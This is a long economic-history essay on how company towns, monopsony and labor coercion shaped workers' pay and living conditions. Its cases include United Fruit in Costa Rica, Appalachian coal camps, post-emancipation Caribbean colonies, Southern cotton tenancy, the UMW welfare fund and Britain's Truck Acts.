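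To test this explanation, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten looked at how close each of the company's districts was to good coffee land. Where coffee gave workers a better outside option in 1973, fewer households were poor in 2000 and 2011. Each additional percentage point in their measure of the outside option was associated with a poverty rate 2.8 points lower. They call this a "heroic calculation" and treat it as suggestive, since areas near coffee farms could have prospered later for other reasons.

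None of this shows that United Fruit paid its workers what they were worth to it. The neighbors across the border are a measure of how else people in the region lived, and a company can leave workers better off than their neighbors while keeping most of what they produce. For that question, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten built a model of the Costa Rican economy in which the company chooses both wages and amenities, meaning services such as schools and hospitals. People decide where to live by comparing wages, prices and amenities, and by weighing the cost of moving. The less readily they move, the less the company has to offer them. The model gives these changes in the company's region, compared with a Costa Rica without the company:

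| | Company is the only employer | Company competes for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Amenities | +38.1% | +11.2% |
| Wages | −7.8% | +14.9% |
| Workers' welfare | +22.9% | +19.1% |

As the only employer, the company pays mostly in schools and hospitals and keeps wages low. Workers are slightly better off than they would be under competition, but only because the model assumes that amenities also make them more productive. Without that assumption, they would be better off under competition. Higher wages would also have let them save money to leave. The model leaves out this advantage because each person in it lives for a single period.

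By the model's estimate, the company's presence raised welfare in the country as a whole by 2.9 percent. If workers had been half as mobile, it would have lowered welfare by 6 percent, because the company could have offered them much less and still kept them. The company's presence would also have lowered welfare, by 1.9 percent, if the government had been able to collect 19 percent of national income in taxes instead of 13 percent, because the government could then have built more schools and hospitals itself.

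In the summary of the later 2021 version, *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2021) still report that the company's effect on welfare improved with workers' mobility, but they give no percentages. In the abstract of the published article, which has the same title, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) report only that the company invested more when workers were more mobile. The 2.9 and 6 percent figures are best taken as one draft's illustration of how much mobility could matter.

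### Who was able to leave

Workers' ability to leave largely reconciles these findings. A West Virginia miner could move to the next mine fairly easily, so a single company could not charge much more or pay much less than its neighbors. Moving to Illinois was harder, and the difference in living standards between the two states lasted. The trackmen who earned less for lack of rival employers were probably too young to move without their families. Fishback found that conditions in the coal towns also varied with the tightness of the labor market, as they would if decent treatment depended on having another job to go to.

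Some of the largest estimates of underpayment in the United States come from professional baseball, which had no company housing. Until 1976, a clause in every player's contract bound him to one team. Boal and Ransom report that players received less than half of what they added to revenue, and possibly as little as a seventh. After that, players with six years' experience could negotiate with other teams, and by 1989 the gap between pay and added revenue was close to zero.

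Workers in Costa Rica could leave to work in the coffee harvest, but their unions were very weak. Communist Party campaigns won higher minimum wages and better conditions in several industries before 1943, but on the plantations, a banana workers' union formed in 1949 had only 104 members by 1952. A strike in 1953 collapsed without concessions, and another in 1955 won minor ones, mostly on housing. By then the company had been building schools and hospitals for decades, so the threat of workers quitting seems to have done more than organized pressure to improve what it provided.

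Black workers did not have the same freedom to quit. Most lived near the Caribbean coast, and restrictions kept them from moving to the Pacific side. In the 2000 and 2011 censuses, non-Black households on former company land had on average 0.21 fewer unmet needs, out of a possible four, than their neighbors just outside it. For Black households the difference was only 0.04. Earlier censuses did not record ethnicity, so these figures date from long after the company had left, and later discrimination may explain part of the contrast.

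United Fruit also grew bananas in Colombia, around Santa Marta and Ciénaga, where soldiers stopped workers from forming unions or leaving the plantations. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten note that the two cities are now among the poorest in Colombia. In Costa Rica, the coffee growers were part of the elite and needed laborers at harvest time, so they had an interest in protecting workers' freedom to move.

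## What gave workers their leverage back?

American miners changed jobs often even before cars were common in the coalfields. A 1923 report found that miners in company towns quit at twice the rate of workers in other industries, according to Marketplace's *In a company town, how much power does the company have?* The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1924) published 1921 figures for 33 coal districts, counting a separation whenever a man was missing from the payroll for at least two pay periods in a row.

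| District | Mainly union? | Separations per 100 jobs | Men who stayed all year, per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan, West Virginia | No | 230 | 25 |
| Pocahontas-Tug River, West Virginia | No | 196 | 32 |
| Panhandle-Fairmont, West Virginia | Yes | 103 | 50 |
| Danville, Illinois | Yes | 48 | 69 |

Together, the mainly nonunion districts had 136 separations per 100 jobs, compared with 78 in the mainly union ones. These figures overstate quitting, because they include men the companies fired or laid off, and count a man twice if he left twice. The pattern still fits Freeman's finding that workers with a way to settle complaints leave less often.

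All this movement did little to improve miners' living standards. A miner who left one company town usually moved to another. Miners left most often in the southern West Virginia fields, where Boyd found that they lived much worse than miners in Illinois.

### Cars, roads and independent shops

A car let a worker live outside the company's land and drive to work. He could then change jobs without moving house, shop at an independent store, and strike without being evicted. A car could therefore improve both his outside option and his fallback during a dispute. Singh considers cars perhaps the biggest cause of the decline of company towns, and Boyd also credits cars and highways.

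The evidence for this is mostly timing. Company towns declined as cars spread, but unions also grew quickly in the 1930s. The architectural historian Margaret Crawford, whom Singh cites, found that companies began selling their houses after they saw unions gaining power. Boal told Singh that company stores kept their prices competitive partly because unions demanded that other stores be allowed nearby. Some company towns ended only because the mine shut, which gave the miners no leverage.

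### When workers are scarce

An employer who cannot find enough workers may offer them more, or may try harder to stop them from leaving. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that allows for both. The employer decides how much to spend on coercion, which includes armed guards, favorable courts and anything else that makes it worse to refuse the job. At the same time, it offers a wage that depends on output. A worker who refuses is left with

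outside option − harm from coercion

and accepts any job that is at least as good as that.

Coercion saves an employer the most on wages when the employer wants hard work. The employer cannot see effort directly, so it pays workers when output is good, and people who work hard earn that pay more often. Coercion lets the employer make each of those payments smaller. Anything that makes a worker's effort more valuable therefore encourages coercion.

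A better outside option for the worker discourages coercion. The employer has to pay more for the same effort, so it asks for less effort and gains less from coercion. The worker benefits from both the better option and the reduced coercion. Suppose her outside option is worth 50 and coercion takes away 20, which leaves her with 30. If her outside option improves to 60 and the employer reduces coercion so that it takes away only 15, she has 45. She gains 15 in total, although her outside option improved by only 10.

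Scarcity acts on both sides of this calculation. With fewer workers, less is produced and its price rises, so each worker's effort is worth more to the employer. But other employers also pay more for scarce workers, which improves their outside options. In the model, scarcity increases coercion if it widens the gap

value of a worker's output − value of her outside option

and reduces coercion if it narrows the gap. Suppose output is worth 100 and the outside option 50, and then the population falls. If output rises to 120 and the outside option to 60, the gap grows from 50 to 60 and employers coerce more. If the outside option rises to 80 instead, the gap shrinks to 40 and they coerce less.

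Coercion by some employers also worsens the outside options of workers elsewhere, because someone who escapes one coercive employer may end up with another.

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Landowners first tried coercion, and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at pre-plague levels and punished workers who left before their contracts ended. Even so, serfdom had largely disappeared from England by 1500. In Eastern Europe, falling populations coincided with more forced labor, which historians call the second serfdom.

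Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that labor scarcity improved workers' outside options much more in the West. Eastern towns were few and weak, so serfs had fewer places to go, and Western Europe was buying large amounts of Eastern farm produce, which made serfs' work more valuable. Studies cited in Saleh's *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor* also link trade booms to more coercion elsewhere, including nineteenth-century Britain and Puerto Rico. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model shows how scarcity could have led to opposite results in East and West, but they did not establish that it did, because they did not measure the effects of outside options or demand for produce in medieval Europe.

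### Land in the sugar colonies

Britain's Caribbean colonies offer a better test, because researchers can compare 14 of them over 75 years. When slavery ended there on August 1, 1838, former slaves began leaving the plantations immediately, and in many colonies more than half had gone by early fall. Wages jumped, but by 1848 they had fallen to their pre-emancipation level. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, attribute the fall to planters using laws, courts and police to keep people from making a living elsewhere.

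Many plantation workers lived in cottages on the estates and grew food on small plots called provision grounds. Planters used both to keep them working. If a worker left mid-season or refused the long harvest hours, the planter evicted him and destroyed his crops. Buying land elsewhere was difficult. In Trinidad, the Crown owned 83 percent of the land and kept it off the market for years. Magistrates, many of them former plantation overseers, treated trespass as theft, so a man could go to jail for entering an abandoned estate.

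Between 1838 and 1913 the price of sugar fell by three quarters. Whether a colony's planters gave up or carried on depended largely on its geography. Almost all of Barbados was suitable for sugar, and plantations owned more than 95 percent of it. St Vincent had fertile hills that were unsuitable for sugar, and 70 percent of its land was still public, according to VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*. In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes destroyed plantations, and low sugar prices made it pointless to rebuild them. Within 20 years, wages there nearly tripled relative to wages in Barbados.

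Planters did not choose the terrain or the weather, so wage differences between these colonies are fairly good evidence of how planters' power affected wages. Dippel and colleagues measured that power by sugar's share of exports, and coercion by the number of people jailed each year relative to the population. Their estimates, converted from logarithms, imply that cheaper sugar on its own cut wages by about 21 percent, which was the whole effect in colonies where sugar remained dominant. Where sugar disappeared, the planters' loss of power raised wages by about 55 percent, for a net increase of about 22 percent. The jailing rate there fell by roughly half.

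The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. By the same estimates, halving sugar's share of exports from 100 to 50 percent would raise wages by about 25 percent. The researchers' later summary for VoxEU gives a 60 percent rise in wages from halving the plantations' economic power, with reduced coercion explaining about three quarters of the rise. The jail figures are also a rough measure, since they include people jailed for ordinary crimes. In Grenada, though, two thirds of court cases between 1850 and 1890 involved the kinds of coercion the study describes.

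In Jamaica, workers left for small farms. The number of small farms owned outright rose from 2,114 in 1838 to 50,000 in 1860 and 111,957 in 1890. By 1890, small farmers and squatters produced 39 percent of the island's exports, up from about 10 percent in 1850.

These results fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model but do not show which of its two effects was stronger. Cheaper sugar made plantation work less valuable, while abandoned land improved workers' outside options, and both should reduce coercion. The study's more important finding is that wages rose even though the plantations, the main employers, needed fewer workers.

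Plentiful land was not enough to give workers leverage if planters could keep them off it, as they could in Trinidad in 1838. Planters also used their political power in less direct ways. Olivier (2018) finds that Jamaica's planters manipulated public investment to influence wages, and that investment rose significantly after 1866, when direct rule from Britain replaced the planters' assembly.

### Organizing the company towns

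Miners in Appalachia could not easily turn to farming, because the coal companies owned the land for miles around. Before 1933 the companies also defeated most attempts to organize the southern fields by evicting union members, shutting out visitors and paying deputies. The companies recruited Eastern European immigrants and Black workers from the South, who had little experience of the coalfields and were at first unorganized. They often housed these recruits separately from native white miners. According to Marketplace, most mining took few specialized skills, so companies could replace troublesome workers.

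Governments sometimes supplied replacements for striking workers. Singh recounts that when miners at the Tennessee Coal and Mining Company struck in 1891, the company fired them all and brought in convicts leased from the state. The miners took up arms, and Tennessee abolished convict leasing in 1896. *Labor Market Institutions in the Gilded Age of American Economic History* finds that nineteenth-century workers struck to get a share of their employers' gains and that the federal government helped employers limit what strikes could achieve.

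In June 1933 the National Industrial Recovery Act promised workers the right to organize. The United Mine Workers sent organizers into the company towns, and by September had signed up most of Appalachia's miners and won a contract covering much of the region. The government's code for the coal industry, approved the same month, barred companies from requiring miners to live in company houses or shop at company stores. The Supreme Court struck down the act in 1935, but the National Labor Relations Act protected organizing from that year on. Boal told Singh that West Virginia became "99.9 percent unionized" after these laws.

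About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, so the union's sudden success owed little to a shortage of miners. A change in the law is a likelier explanation, since many of these miners had tried to organize before and the companies had stopped them.

Contracts in fields that the union had organized earlier show what miners gained. Under the 1924 agreement for the Fairmont field in northern West Virginia, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reprinted, miners could elect and pay a checkweighman to watch the company weigh their coal. Companies paid miners by the ton, so a scale that read light cut their pay. A man who dug eight tons with a pick at 87.6 cents a ton earned $7.01, but lost 35 cents of that if the scale read 5 percent light. That loss would be proportionally more than twice what the higher food prices at company stores cost a miner in southern West Virginia.

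The contract gave employees the right "to trade where they please" but left company housing in place, and companies still deducted rent from pay. It also barred companies from giving free rent, coal and lights as bonuses. Without that rule, a company could have used these extras to lure workers from its rivals while officially paying the union rate.

Protection against unfair dismissal probably mattered more to a miner in a company house than the clause about shopping, because losing his job could mean losing his home. If a foreman fired him, a committee of three miners could take up his case, and if he won, he got back his job and his lost wages. One foreman promised a miner two hours' extra pay a day, then tried to cut it to one. The miner refused, stayed away for a morning and lost his job, but he was reinstated with back pay. In return for these protections, the union promised not to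 strike during the contract and accepted fines of $2 a day for each man who struck.

In some periods union miners earned 30 to 40 percent more than nonunion miners, according to Marketplace. Part of the gap may reflect differences between mines. Unions also made mining safer, though estimates vary widely. Boal told Singh that unions cut deaths by about 30 percent, while Marketplace cites an estimate that the death rate was as much as 83 percent lower in union mines.

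### Food and shelter during a strike

A union with no money could still lose, because strikers have to eat. The number of weeks a family can hold out is

savings ÷ (weekly spending − weekly aid)

Suppose a miner's family has $60 saved and needs $10 a week for food and $5 for everything else. The company has enough coal in stock to supply its customers for eight weeks. Without help, the family runs out of money in four weeks. It lasts six weeks if someone else provides half the food, and twelve if someone else provides all of it. In that last case, the company has to settle first or lose its customers.

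In the bargaining formula, free food raises the miner's fallback and makes him less impatient, which may also increase his share of the gain. The food has to come from a source the employer cannot cut off. Caribbean workers grew much of their own food on provision grounds, but these gave them little protection in a dispute because the planter could take back the land.

Unions paid for food out of strike funds and, at Paint Creek, put up tents for evicted families. Public aid was harder for an employer to exhaust than a strike fund. In 1933 the Federal Emergency Relief Administration, which funded relief for the unemployed, decided that needy strikers could generally receive it too. The modern food stamp program began in 1961, and its first recipients lived in McDowell County, West Virginia, which had been full of company towns. Strikers with low enough incomes could get food stamps until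 1981, when Congress barred households from becoming eligible as a result of a member going on strike. Supporters of the change argued that the government should not subsidize one side of a dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1988.

Miners at Brookside in Harlan County, Kentucky, struck for 13 months starting in 1973, when strikers could still get food stamps. Most families' savings would have run out long before then, but the miners also had a national union's support, so it is unclear how much of the strike's length was due to food stamps.

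### Which causes mattered most?

The evidence is strongest that workers gained leverage from having a way to make a living that employers did not control. The Caribbean study compares similar colonies over many years, and much of the difference between them came from geography and storms. The evidence is next strongest for legally protected organizing. Union membership rose quickly in 1933 despite mass unemployment, and union miners had better pay and safer work, although nobody can cleanly separate the union's effect from that of the New Deal laws. Cars probably helped too, but they spread at about the same time as unions. The case for food aid rests mainly on arithmetic, along with a few long strikes. Labor scarcity is the least dependable cause, because it could lead employers to coerce workers more.

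Most of these causes worked only because some employer still needed workers. Scarce workers gain leverage only if employers want to hire them, and a car is little use to a miner if no other mine is hiring. A strike hurts a company only if it cannot operate without the strikers. Land was different, since a Jamaican family could live on its own farm after the nearest plantation closed. Food aid also keeps people fed whether or not anyone wants to hire them, but it strengthens a strike only while the employer is losing something. In the example above, free food lets the miner outlast the company's eight weeks of coal. If machines could keep digging, the coal would not run out, and the strike would give the company no reason to settle even if the miner had food for a year.

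## What happened to housing and provisions when employers needed fewer workers?

In the two decades after the Second World War, machines took over much of the work of picking American cotton and loading American coal. Planters and coal operators, who had supplied their workers with housing and other necessities, came to need far fewer workers. Cotton tenants had little way to hold a planter to his side of the bargain once he no longer needed their labor. The miners' union, however, had won a royalty on every ton of coal, which operators owed no matter how few men they employed.

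### Cotton tenants and their patrons

A tenant on good terms with his planter could expect more than a house and a share of the crop. Alston and Ferrie (1999), in *The Economics of Paternalism*, list medical care, credit, fuel, a garden plot, help in old age, support through a bad season and intervention with the sheriff or the judge. In return, the tenant owed reliable work and some deference. Alston and Ferrie call this arrangement paternalism and treat it as a bargain. Black tenants particularly needed a protector because the law in the segregated South was hostile to them.

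*Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) describes an unwritten contract in which workers gave faithful service in exchange for goods they could not buy on the market. Planters gained from this because it was costly to supervise tenants and to replace those who left. Tenants would have had less reason to be loyal if the government had offered them the same help. *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (Alston and Ferrie, 1985) gives this as one reason southern legislators resisted federal welfare in the 1930s. Long-serving southerners chaired powerful committees in Congress, which gave them something close to a veto. Congress left farm workers out of the Social Security Act of 1935. In 1943 southern members helped slash the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to distressed tenants and sought better terms in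 their contracts.

International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical cotton picker in 1948. Alston and Ferrie argue that planters with machines had little reason to keep providing for a loyal workforce, or to stop the federal government from doing so, and that southern legislators let the large welfare programs of the 1960s pass. Collins, reviewing their book in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, adds that planters may even have wanted the government to take over their obligations to old and poor workers.

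The South had 1.83 million tenant farms in 1935, 905,000 in 1950 and 254,000 in 1964, according to the Census of Agriculture's *Number of Negro and Other Nonwhite Farm Operators, by Regions and States*. More than half of that loss came before mechanical pickers harvested much cotton. The decline in Black farmers, including owners, fits the machine's timing better. Their number fell by 18 percent in the 1940s and by 67 percent between 1950 and 1964.

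Federal policy drove out many of the earlier tenants. From 1933, the Agricultural Adjustment Act paid landowners to plant less cotton. Whatley argues in *Labor for the Picking* that these payments made land more valuable to hold but did not guarantee tenants a share of the gain, so landlords began replacing tenants and mules with wage workers and machinery. *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* reports that the program played a significant role in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, who were laborers paid with part of the crop. Landlords who displaced them broke the program's rules.

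### Did planters push tenants out?

The mechanical cotton picker may have replaced tenants who had already left for better jobs. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21 percent to machines. Donald Holley, in his history of the mechanical picker, put the shares at 60 and 40 percent, though Heinicke (2002), in *Second Emancipation*, objects that Holley's wage data omit important costs of hiring hand pickers.

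Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, use better cost data for 12 states and reach the opposite conclusion. Picking pay fell by 31 percent in real terms between 1949 and 1964. If workers had been leaving faster than planters stopped needing them, planters would have had to raise pay. In their main model, cheaper machines account for 47 percent of the yearly decline in hand picking, and better pay elsewhere accounts for only 4 percent. The machines' share ranges from 10 to 65 percent in other versions of the model, so the fall in pay is stronger evidence than any one of these percentages.

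Their figures for the Mississippi Delta states also show how replacement cost put pressure on pay:

| Cost per pound of cotton, 1960 prices | 1949 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by hand | 11.8 cents | 7.7 cents |
| Picked by machine | 9.4 cents | 5.6 cents |

Hand picking became 35 percent cheaper, mostly at the pickers' expense, and the machine still undercut it.

In 1949, machine picking was already cheaper than hand picking in the Delta, yet many planters went on using hand pickers for years. One reason was that cotton also needed thinning and weeding, which people did best until the late 1950s. A planter who needed workers in early summer had a reason to keep families on his land, and those families could also pick in the fall. Once chemicals killed the weeds, planters no longer had that reason to keep them. Some planters kept the tenants they had and replaced them with machines only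 as they left. Others told families to leave. Mae Bertha Carter, who left a cotton farm in those years, remembered the arrival of the mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm." The federal government had subsidized the new machinery and methods, but petitions to retrain or relocate displaced farm workers failed.

The political half of Alston and Ferrie's account is more open to dispute. J. Morgan Kousser, reviewing their book for the Independent Institute, points out that nobody knows how many tenants received these benefits or how generous they were. If few tenants received them, planters may have opposed federal welfare simply to keep wages low. California's large farms offered migrant workers no such protection, and their owners fought government interference just as hard. Congress also extended Social Security to farm workers in steps in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before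 most planters had a mechanical picker. By 1965, nearly 40 percent of Black adults in the South had registered to vote, so southern politicians had to consider voters other than planters.

Whether planters wanted loyal workers or only cheap ones made little difference to the tenants. In both cases, planters had a reason to keep tenants from getting help elsewhere, until machines could pick the crop. The objection based on the Social Security dates is harder to answer, because the dates are evidence against both explanations.

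### Houses and stores in the coalfields

Underground, loading machines replaced the men who shoveled coal by hand. Strip mining, which removes the ground above a seam, needed even fewer workers. In June 1948 a crew of 19 at a West Virginia mine set a record by loading 1,536 tons in a shift, or about 81 tons a man. The United Mine Workers had 400,000 working miners in 1945, 200,000 in 1955 and 90,000 in the early 1960s, according to Southern Exposure's *The Rise and Fall of the UMW Fund*.

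Weak demand for coal also eliminated jobs. At Gary, West Virginia, a town built by U.S. Steel, coal production fell by 28 percent between 1955 and 1960 and the workforce by 38 percent. If output per worker had stayed the same, the workforce would have fallen by only 28 percent, so lower output explains about three quarters of the cut. Singh blames most of the decline on foreign competition.

After the 1930s, companies sold off houses to miners. A miner who bought one no longer had to fear eviction, but the house did little to help him move away if the town's only large employer was cutting jobs. People left Gary in large numbers in the 1960s, and its schools and company stores closed. By 2020 it had 772 residents. Families on United Fruit's former land in Costa Rica fared better after the company left.

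### A royalty on every ton

The miners' union first asked for a royalty of 10 cents a ton in 1945, to pay for medical care. The operators refused that year and the next, so the miners walked out on April 1, 1946. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, President Truman had Interior Secretary Julius Krug seize the mines, but the miners still would not go back. After a week Krug agreed to a welfare and retirement fund under three trustees.

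The royalty began at 5 cents a ton and reached 40 cents by October 1952, according to Southern Exposure, although Ginger puts the later rate at 50 cents. By June 1952 the fund had taken in $476 million and spent $387 million. The union's president, John L. Lewis, was committed to mechanizing the mines. The union let operators cut their workforces while they paid the royalty on each ton the machines produced.

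A charge on coal raises money more reliably than a charge on wages when machines replace miners. Suppose a mine produces 1,000 tons a day with 150 men and pays 40 cents a ton, or $400 a day. If machines let 50 men produce the same amount, the mine still pays $400, or $8 per working miner instead of $2.67. A charge on payroll would fall by two thirds unless wages rose.

Under the bargaining formula, such a claim could leave the technician at the automated plant better off. She earned 25 when her fallback was 20 and the producer's fallback, using a machine instead of her, was 70. If the producer must pay her 15 out of its output whether she works or not, her fallback rises to 35 and the producer's drops to 55. The gain from cooperating is still 10, so she ends up with 40. If a better machine then makes her unnecessary, she keeps 35 instead of 20. But if the 15 stops when her job does, neither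 fallback changes. The producer can offset the 15 by paying her less in other ways, so her total stays at 25 and falls to 20 once the better machine replaces her.

### What the fund bought and whom it left out

Before the fund existed, coal companies chose the doctors, and miners paid for them through wage deductions. A federal survey under the 1946 agreement rated three quarters of coalfield hospitals inadequate. The fund's staff searched for disabled miners, some of whom had been bedridden for as long as 20 years, and sent them by chartered plane and railroad car to leading rehabilitation centers. By the end of 1955, 97,000 disabled miners had received rehabilitation, and some 27,000 of them were working again, mostly outside mining. Of 1,113 who had been bedridden, 1,041 could now walk or use a wheelchair.

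The fund also paid pensions, helped set up clinics with salaried doctors, and opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, West Virginia and Virginia in 1955 and 1956. Local medical societies fought the fund, partly because it refused to pay doctors who operated needlessly or sent too many patients to hospital.

The fund's income did not depend on how many miners had jobs, but a miner's right to benefits depended on having one. When money ran short in 1960, the trustees withdrew health cards in a single day from 35,000 miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and from thousands of widows and other dependents. Many of the people hurt most by mechanization thus lost their share of what the machines produced. Two years later the fund put its hospitals up for sale, and a Presbyterian mission board bought them for $8 million, nearly all of it federal money.

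The royalty had several weaknesses. Its income rose and fell with coal production, and its rate in the early 1960s was still the same as in 1952. Only mines under union contract paid it, while nonunion strip mines were spreading in the West. By the 1970s many nonunion operators were offering their workers an equal sum in cash and warning them that joining the union would mean supporting 80,000 retired miners. Strikes also hurt the fund, because they cut off the royalties that paid for the miners' own care.

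Control of the money was also a problem. Tony Boyle, the second union president after Lewis, kept between $14 million and $75 million of it in accounts that earned no interest at a bank the union controlled. In 1971 a federal judge ruled for 17,000 miners and widows who had sued, and ordered new trustees.

The 1974 contract split the fund so that working miners could have better pensions without a steep rise in royalties. Miners who had already retired could get at most $250 a month, while those who retired later averaged $425. In June 1977 the operators refused to move money between the parts to cover a shortfall, and the trustees made families pay the first $250 of a hospital bill and 40 percent of other care, up to $500. About 90,000 miners struck for ten weeks, but the next contract let each company buy private insurance instead.

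Southern Exposure suggests that the operators engineered the crisis to break the union. They had failed to open planned mines, which cost the fund more than the strikes did. They had also drained a reserve that could have paid for working miners' care until the contract expired. But the union had agreed to that transfer, which makes a deliberate plot harder to believe. Lewis had noted in the 1950s that the operators could end the fund when each contract expired "by refusal to continue it."

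The pensions outlasted the health plan, and by 2016 Congress was considering bills to spend up to $490 million a year on them. Greszler (2016), in *Government Intervention in Coal Mining Seven Decades Ago No Justification for Pension Bailout Today*, opposed the bills, arguing that the government had only facilitated the 1946 agreement and that the union and trustees were responsible for the money. Congress rescued the pensions in 2019.

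### The longshore agreement of 1960

Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, shipping and cargo-handling companies on the Pacific coast agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. In exchange, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union accepted new machines and gave up work rules that had limited the weight of loads and required extra men. The money paid for early retirement, lump sums for men who retired after long service, and a guaranteed weekly income if machines reduced the work. The companies also promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of the new methods.

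Because the companies' payment was fixed, a slump in cargo could not reduce it, whereas a slump in coal had reduced the coal royalty. But if machines saved more than expected, the companies kept the difference. From the start, the agreement excluded partially registered men and casual workers from the guarantee, though they did the same work. Like the miners in 1946, the longshoremen bargained while they could still stop the work. The companies' payments, like the coal royalty, lasted only as long as the contract, so the union had to bargain again in 1966, when employers had already won much of the freedom they had paid for.

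## Did laws on how wages are paid protect workers?

The coal royalty and the longshore payments bound only the companies that signed a contract, while a statute could bind every employer in a trade. For over a century, the usual remedy for company stores was a law requiring employers to pay wages in money. Such a law doesn't stop employers from paying less. It also doesn't control how much food and housing the wages will buy, which depends on who besides the employer sells them nearby.

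### The British Truck Acts

Britain's Truck Act of 1831, reprinted in Redgrave and Scrivener's 1895 handbook of factory law, was severe as written. Employers had to pay the whole wage in coin, or in banknotes if the worker agreed, and could not dictate where he spent it. A worker who received goods instead could sue for his full wage, with nothing subtracted for the goods. An employer who paid a man £1 in flour therefore risked owing him another £1 in money. The fine for a first offense was up to £10, rising to £100 for a third. Magistrates could give an informer up to £20 of the fine, according to the Birmingham Daily Post in *Prescot Watchmakers and the "Truck System" 1871*.

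The Act applied only to certain trades and excluded farm workers and domestic servants. With a worker's written consent, an employer could still deduct rent, fuel, medicine, miners' tools, and meals cooked and eaten on the premises. The charge for fuel and tools could not exceed their "real and true value", but the Act set no such limit on rent. A mine owner could still evict his workers or raise their rents without breaking the Act.

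Parliament gave no official the job of enforcing the Act, and 40 years later some employers were still paying in goods. Two commissioners investigated at Prescot, near Liverpool, where about 500 men made the inner works of watches. William Chesworth told them he had earned 35 shillings for a job, but his employer, who also kept a provision shop, gave him one shilling in cash and the rest in food. Other shops charged 7 or 8 pence for what had cost him 10. If all the food was overpriced by that much, his 34 shillings' worth would have cost only 24 to 27 shillings elsewhere. After he complained, the employer gave him no more work.

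Some Prescot workers had to accept watches to get work. James Smith took one priced at £6 and sold it for £3. Employers who paid in cash suffered too, because those who paid in goods could undercut them. One manufacturer had seen watch movements on sale in Coventry for 15 percent less than it cost him to make them. The town had no union, and a grocer who had once made watches said the men had never struck because each feared another would take his work. William Dyson said he had lost his job for signing the petition that led to the inquiry.

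### Paying in coin and getting it back

Coal and iron companies in western Scotland avoided the Act by paying in coin and making sure they got much of it back. They paid wages every two weeks or every month, and many workers ran out of money in between. A worker could usually get an advance either by paying a charge called poundage, commonly 2.5 to 5 percent of the advance, or by agreeing to spend most of the money at the company store.

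At the Carnbroe ironworks, the store was less than 70 yards from the cash office, and the storekeeper tried to get back about three quarters of every advance. His clerk compared the cash office's slips with the store's accounts and listed the men who had spent too little. The storekeeper then decided who would get no more advances. *General Description of the Truck System*, which records the official inquiry in Scotland, reports a common belief there that this was legal as long as the only threat was the loss of future advances. Some managers threatened more. When work was slack, the storekeeper and a foreman at Carnbroe had discussed whom to dismiss and had chosen men who did not usually take advances.

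The company used store credit even for money that workers gave each other. When a child of the miner William Dodds died, his workmates pledged £1 4s. from their next pay to help him. The company's clerk gave him half in cash and half in store credit. Two weeks later a second child died, and the clerk insisted on paying most of that collection in credit, although Dodds said he needed the money for the burial.

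A miner who wanted to prosecute under the Act had to hire a lawyer at his own expense and sue in his own name, against the company that employed him and often housed him. The public prosecutor for the Hamilton district said he had never received a complaint under the Act and would not pursue one. The sheriff of Renfrewshire said the Act was "in abeyance altogether" because nobody was responsible for enforcing it.

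Unions could resist truck in ways a single miner could not. The Scottish inquiry found that truck did not take hold where workers were thoroughly organized, and a miners' leader testified that it had been an issue in every large Scottish strike for 28 years. In some English districts, anti-truck societies also backed prosecutions. Shopkeepers lost customers to truck, and employers who paid cash faced competitors who used it to undercut their prices, so both had reason to support these efforts.

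This enforcement was far from complete. In *Scrip as private money, monetary monopoly, and the rent‐seeking state in Britain*, Tan (2011) finds that scrip still made up 38 percent of wages in some areas after the middle of the century. Frank, in *Workers, Unions and Payment in Kind*, argues that truck was far more common than historians had recognized. Tan also argues that Parliament banned truck partly to protect the state's profit from issuing money, which would help explain why it did so little to ensure that workers benefited.

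### Inspectors, then fines

The Truck Amendment Act of 1887 dealt with most of these weaknesses. It covered nearly all manual workers except domestic servants and made factory and mine inspectors responsible for enforcement. It banned interest on customary advances, which made poundage illegal, and it barred employers from dismissing workers over where they shopped. It also prevented employers from judging cases against others in their own trade.

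The law now also applied to farms. Farmers could still provide food as part of a laborer's pay, but not alcohol. Courts convicted several farmers around Worcester for paying partly in cider, and a mass meeting of farmers appealed to the home secretary in 1901 with little effect, according to Worcester People and Places.

Employers could still take back wages through fines. In 1888 and 1889, judges ruled that "wages" meant what a worker was due after any deductions in his contract, so a fine for lateness or spoiled work did not count as truck. The Truck Act of 1896 then allowed such deductions if they were fair and reasonable and the employer had either a signed agreement or a notice on the wall. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one MP objected that this gave legal recognition to contracts that the earlier Acts had treated as void. He said those Acts were based on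 the assumption that a workman was not free to refuse, so his consent to a deduction should not count.

Early the next year, the MP S. Woods asked the home secretary about several large railway companies and some printers that he said had posted long lists of new fines. Hansard records his question, but this is not evidence of how common the practice was. It also records his complaint two days later that inspectors had no power over railways. From 1904 to 1906, inspectors brought 136 truck cases and won 93. The average fine was never more than £1 10s., well below the £10 that the 1831 Act allowed for a first offense.

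By the 1980s, the laws mattered mainly because they let manual workers insist on cash. Kenneth Clarke, the minister who introduced the bill to repeal them, said that paying a worker in cash cost an employer about 50 pence, while the cheapest alternative cost 4 pence. Employers still made 39 percent of wage payments in cash, compared with 5 percent in West Germany, according to Hansard (1986). The government also argued that the old rules on deductions were unclear, left out most office workers, and applied criminal law to contract disputes (Hansard, 1986).

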